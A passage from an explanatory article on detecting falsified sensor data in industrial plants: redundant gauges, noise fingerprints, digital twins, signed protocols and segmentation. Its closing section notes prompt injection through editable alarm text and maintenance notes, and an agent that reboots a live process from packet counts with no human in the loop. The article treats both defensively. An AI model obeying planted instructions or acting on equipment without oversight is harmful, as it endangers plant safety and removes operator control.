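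Neighboring controllers can supply partly independent evidence. In *A Convolutional Neural Network-LSTM Based Physical Sensor Anomaly Detector for Interdependent SCADA*, Das, Werth and Morris (2025) put a detector into each of twelve PLCs in a simulated oil terminal. The PLCs share their readings directly, and each detector predicts what its neighbors' sensors should report and raises an alarm if a reading falls outside the expected range. The detectors found several cases in which more than one sensor gave false readings, without disturbing the PLCs' real-time work.

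Exchanging readings took an average of 2.2 seconds when every PLC had a direct link to every other, but only 13 milliseconds when the PLCs were grouped into clusters. Das and colleagues point out that the detector reads whatever is in its PLC's memory, including falsified values. An intruder who controls that PLC could also tamper with the detector inside it, so detection would then depend on the neighboring PLCs.

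### How far apart two honest gauges should be

Comparing gauges on separate paths is easier than predicting what one of them should read. Suppose each gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, so the difference between two gauges has a standard deviation of 1.4 centimeters. If the errors follow a bell curve and a computer compares the gauges once a minute, a tolerance of 4 centimeters produces about seven false alarms a day, as many as the learned detector in the first section. A tolerance of 6 centimeters produces about one a month.

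A learned detector would usually miss attacks at such a strict setting. The comparison would still catch an intruder trying to overflow the tank, because hiding the overflow means falsifying the level by far more than 6 centimeters. The intruder also can't build up the error a little each minute without being noticed, as is possible when a detector only checks each change in level.

A real gauge may lose its calibration and be 7 centimeters off for weeks, and the alarm will persist until someone recalibrates it. The alarm is a nuisance, but it reveals a fault that the operator would want to know about. Two gauges of the same model may also fail together, for instance if foam on the water disturbs both, so it is better to use gauges that work on different principles.

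### Noise and sound

Some researchers try to authenticate a sensor by its noise instead of adding a second sensor. Small manufacturing differences give each sensor a slightly different noise pattern, and the physical process adds its own noise. *NoiSense* (2017) proposes using these patterns as fingerprints to detect falsified measurements. *Noise Matters* (Ahmed et al., 2018, cited in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, 2020) combines sensor noise with process noise. *Time Constant* (2024) extends the idea to actuators by measuring how a device and the process respond to a change.

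If a gauge's readings normally vary by 2 millimeters around the true level, a fingerprint of this variation can expose a frozen reading, which has none, and made-up readings, which may have the wrong amount. But an old recording replayed from the same gauge contains genuine noise. So do live readings from which the attacker has subtracted 50 centimeters, because subtracting a constant leaves the variation unchanged. The fingerprint is evidence that a signal came from a particular sensor, but it doesn't establish when the signal was produced or whether it has been altered since. A secret watermark in the commands can help detect replayed recordings, as long as the attacker doesn't know the watermark.

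A fingerprint detector also works only if the noise is still present in the data it receives. If the archive rounds levels to the nearest centimeter, a variation of 2 millimeters mostly disappears. Control Global similarly complains that the converters that turn analog sensor values into network packets filter the signal. The detector therefore works best near the sensor. The same 2020 survey also cites research on how temperature affects noise in piezoelectric transducers, the vibrating elements in some sensors. A fingerprint recorded in summer might cause false alarms in winter, and updating it carries the same poisoning risk as updating a car's voltage fingerprints.

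Sound can help show whether equipment is running. *Discussing the Feasibility of Acoustic Sensors for Side Channel-aided Industrial Intrusion Detection* (2019) recommends adding acoustic sensors to old plants because they fit alongside equipment that is hard to update and are relatively independent of the process. A microphone could reveal that a pump is running while the SCADA screen shows it as off, much as staff at Natanz could have heard the rotors change speed. However, a microphone can't distinguish a level of 2.00 meters from one of 4.50 meters. The paper also warns that interpreting the recordings requires an understanding of the process.

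The PLC itself also gives off signals that can be measured. *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017) uses such measurements to detect intrusions in industrial controllers, and *Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (2017) uses electromagnetic emissions to follow a controller's program without touching the device. This could be a good way to find altered programs like those of 2026, because it doesn't rely on the PLC's own reports. It wouldn't help against a false sensor reading, because the PLC would still be running the correct program, only on false data.

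### Digital twins and their inputs

A digital twin is a simulation that runs alongside the plant and calculates what the plant should be doing. What it can detect depends on where it gets its inputs.

Suppose an intruder deletes the rule that stops the pump at 4.00 meters but leaves the telemetry alone. The twin still has the rule, so it stops its simulated pump. The real level keeps rising by 2 centimeters a minute while the simulated one falls by, say, 1 centimeter a minute. After four minutes they are 12 centimeters apart, and a twin with a tolerance of 10 centimeters raises an alarm, whereas a mass balance would have missed the attack.

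The intruder could also falsify the telemetry to show that the pump is off, the inflow is zero and the level is falling by 1 centimeter a minute. The twin would use these values as inputs, calculate the same fall and detect no discrepancy. An electricity meter on the pump's supply, read over a separate line, would show that the pump is drawing power. If the twin used that measurement instead of the reported pump state, its predicted level would rise while the reported level fell.

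A twin also needs periodic correction, because small errors in its flow measurements add up. If operators reset it to the reported level every hour, an attacker can shift the reading by 3 centimeters an hour without ever exceeding the tolerance. Resetting it to the reading from an independent gauge avoids this.

A related system, SCADMAN, checks whether the controllers across a whole plant behave as they should. *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) tested it on seven days of data from a six-stage water treatment plant with 68 sensors and actuators. Checking the controllers together should make it harder for an intruder to hide in one of them, because readings from the others limit what that controller could plausibly be doing. But like the twin, a check based on the plant's own telemetry is weak against an intruder who can falsify all of it.

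### What a signature proves

Authenticated industrial protocols sign each message, which proves that it came unaltered from the holder of a particular key. As in a car, a counter in the signed data prevents replay. The signature does not prove that the value is true, because a PLC with a false input or a malicious program can still send a false level of 2.00 meters with a valid signature.

The table compares three checks on the level reading that a detector receives. It assumes the PLC signs its readings, and the probe and the second gauge each have their own route to the operator.

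| Where the intruder falsifies the level | PLC's signature | Probe on the PLC's input wire | Second gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sensor or its amplifier | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| In the PLC's program | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| On the network after the PLC | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| On the server, after it has checked the signature | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |

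A plant with thousands of signals can't add a second gauge for every one, even though that looks like the best check. Digital signatures can cover every message from a PLC once the equipment supports them. They also protect commands, which a second gauge does not.

Most OT networks still have neither authentication nor encryption, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance written with other US departments. Cost and fear of delays are familiar reasons, but Help Net Security reports that many operators interviewed by CISA also mistakenly thought secure communication meant encrypting all traffic, which would make monitoring and troubleshooting harder. Signing alone leaves messages readable, so detectors that rely on process data can still work. CISA recommends signing broadly and encrypting only where secrecy matters, as with passwords.

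Certificates, which link a key to a device, are another obstacle. Most of the operators interviewed found them difficult to manage and needed outside help. Operators often look after the field devices while security teams look after the certificates, so nobody may be fully in charge of renewing them. CISA's zero-trust guidance argues that an expired certificate won't halt operations if messages are signed but not encrypted. This is true only if the receiver accepts messages with expired certificates. Some operators have considered allowing this at first and tightening the rule later. This seems a reasonable compromise if each expired certificate also triggers a warning, because otherwise nobody may ever tighten the rule.

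Some plants could start authenticating their data without buying much new equipment. CISA says that newer protocols often have security features that are switched off to simplify integration or to keep old equipment working. For devices without such features, a gateway can protect the traffic between sites. However, an intruder between the PLC and the gateway can still change a reading, and the gateway will sign the false value. In-vehicle networks also have problems with keys and delays, but a manufacturer can plan the whole car at once.

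### Sensors first, or the network first?

Control Global argues that the industry has neglected its sensors. Published vulnerability notices cover devices on computer networks, while process sensors lack security and authentication. If a sensor is inaccurate or compromised, the operator's whole picture of the plant is doubtful, even if the network is well protected.

The opposing view is that keeping intruders away from the equipment should come first. CISA calls network segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, one of the most effective controls in operational technology and often the primary line of defense. It adds that segmentation "alone is not foolproof", because people connect networks meant to be isolated or misconfigure the boundaries.

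The 2026 attacks give most small utilities a strong reason to restrict access before adding sensors. Better sensors would have helped some victims notice the attacks, but closing the internet connection would have kept most of the intruders out. It would also have protected every controller behind that connection, whereas each added gauge checks only one reading.

Segmentation can't detect a false reading from a faulty gauge, a dishonest insider or an intruder who has already got through. A second, independent gauge can, and it is useful even without an attack because it also finds ordinary faults. A utility could therefore secure its remote access first, then add independent gauges where a hidden error would be most dangerous, such as on a chlorine dosing line or a tank above a road. Grid operators face the same choice when they decide which meters to protect. Xiao and Weng conclude from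 their grid experiments that operators need defenses beyond checking whether measurements agree.

The two investments also support each other. If the second gauge and the plant network share a remote-access gateway, an intruder who gets through it may reach both. Segmentation keeps the second gauge's data path separate.

### Rules, guidance and AI that reads telemetry

In June 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved CIP-015-1, a reliability standard that will require operators of the more important US grid systems to monitor traffic within their protected networks for anomalies. This addresses intruders who have already passed the outer defenses, but monitoring traffic could still miss a false measurement in an otherwise normal message.

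The main international guidance on AI in industrial plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a voluntary document that nine agencies from seven countries published that December. It advises operators to train staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage measurements, and against their own senses. It also recommends keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

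Checking telemetry against other sensors is good advice, but operators should also consider how each sensor's data reaches them. If a vibration sensor and a level gauge both report through a compromised PLC, the attacker can falsify both readings.

The guidance is stricter about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can produce plausible but false information. Falsified telemetry can make their output wrong even when they summarize the data correctly. For example, if an operator asks an assistant whether the tank is all right, and the falsified archive shows 2.00 meters with the pump off, the assistant can report those values accurately and still be wrong about the tank. A fluent explanation may also make the operator less inclined to go and check the tank.

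The guidance lists another risk, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Besides numerical readings such as levels, an assistant may read alarm descriptions, maintenance notes and device names, which someone could edit. An assistant would be safer if it could not change the process and listed the source of every reading behind its answer. The operator could then see if three reassuring values all came from one PLC.

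Some developers want AI to act as well as advise. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an agent, trained on 14 days of network traffic, that uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. Packet counts can indicate an intrusion, but they don't show how full a tank is or whether a restart would be safe. This agent is a good example of why the 2025 guidance advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop.

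In a survey described by Markovic (2026) in *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 58% of industrial organizations had seen malware built to evade OT security tools, and only 18% were very confident that they could detect AI threats.

### What to do when two sources disagree

When gauges A and B read 2.00 meters and C reads 4.50, the operator doesn't yet know whether C is broken or the PLC is compromised. The operator first has to decide what to do with the pump, which depends on how quickly each mistake would cause harm.

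If C is right and the pump keeps running, the level rises by 2 centimeters a minute and the 5-meter tank overflows in 25 minutes. If A and B are right and the operator stops the pump, the level falls by 1 centimeter a minute and the tank runs dry in 200 minutes. Stopping the pump is the better choice because it leaves about three hours to send someone to the site. If the tank were nearly empty and there were a hospital downstream, keeping the pump running might be better. The operator should also stop the pump at its own switch if possible, since a compromised PLC may ignore a remote command or falsely confirm it.

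The person at the tank can read a gauge bolted to its side or measure the level by hand. If C was wrong, the problem is probably an ordinary fault that needs repair. If A and B were both wrong by the same amount, the operator should suspect the PLC and compare its program with a trusted copy, because two gauges are unlikely to fail that way at once. Before restarting or reloading the PLC, someone should save its program and logs, which may be the only evidence of what the intruder did.

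A night-shift operator shouldn't have to make these decisions alone. CISA advises utilities to prepare decision charts and to name in advance the people who may disconnect or shut down equipment. In its examples, shutting down can limit the harm to a financial loss if an intruder has compromised a safety network, but the plant may reasonably keep running if the compromised machine is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected. For a disputed tank level, the chart should list how long the tank would take to overflow or run dry, and the phone number of someone who can get there before then.
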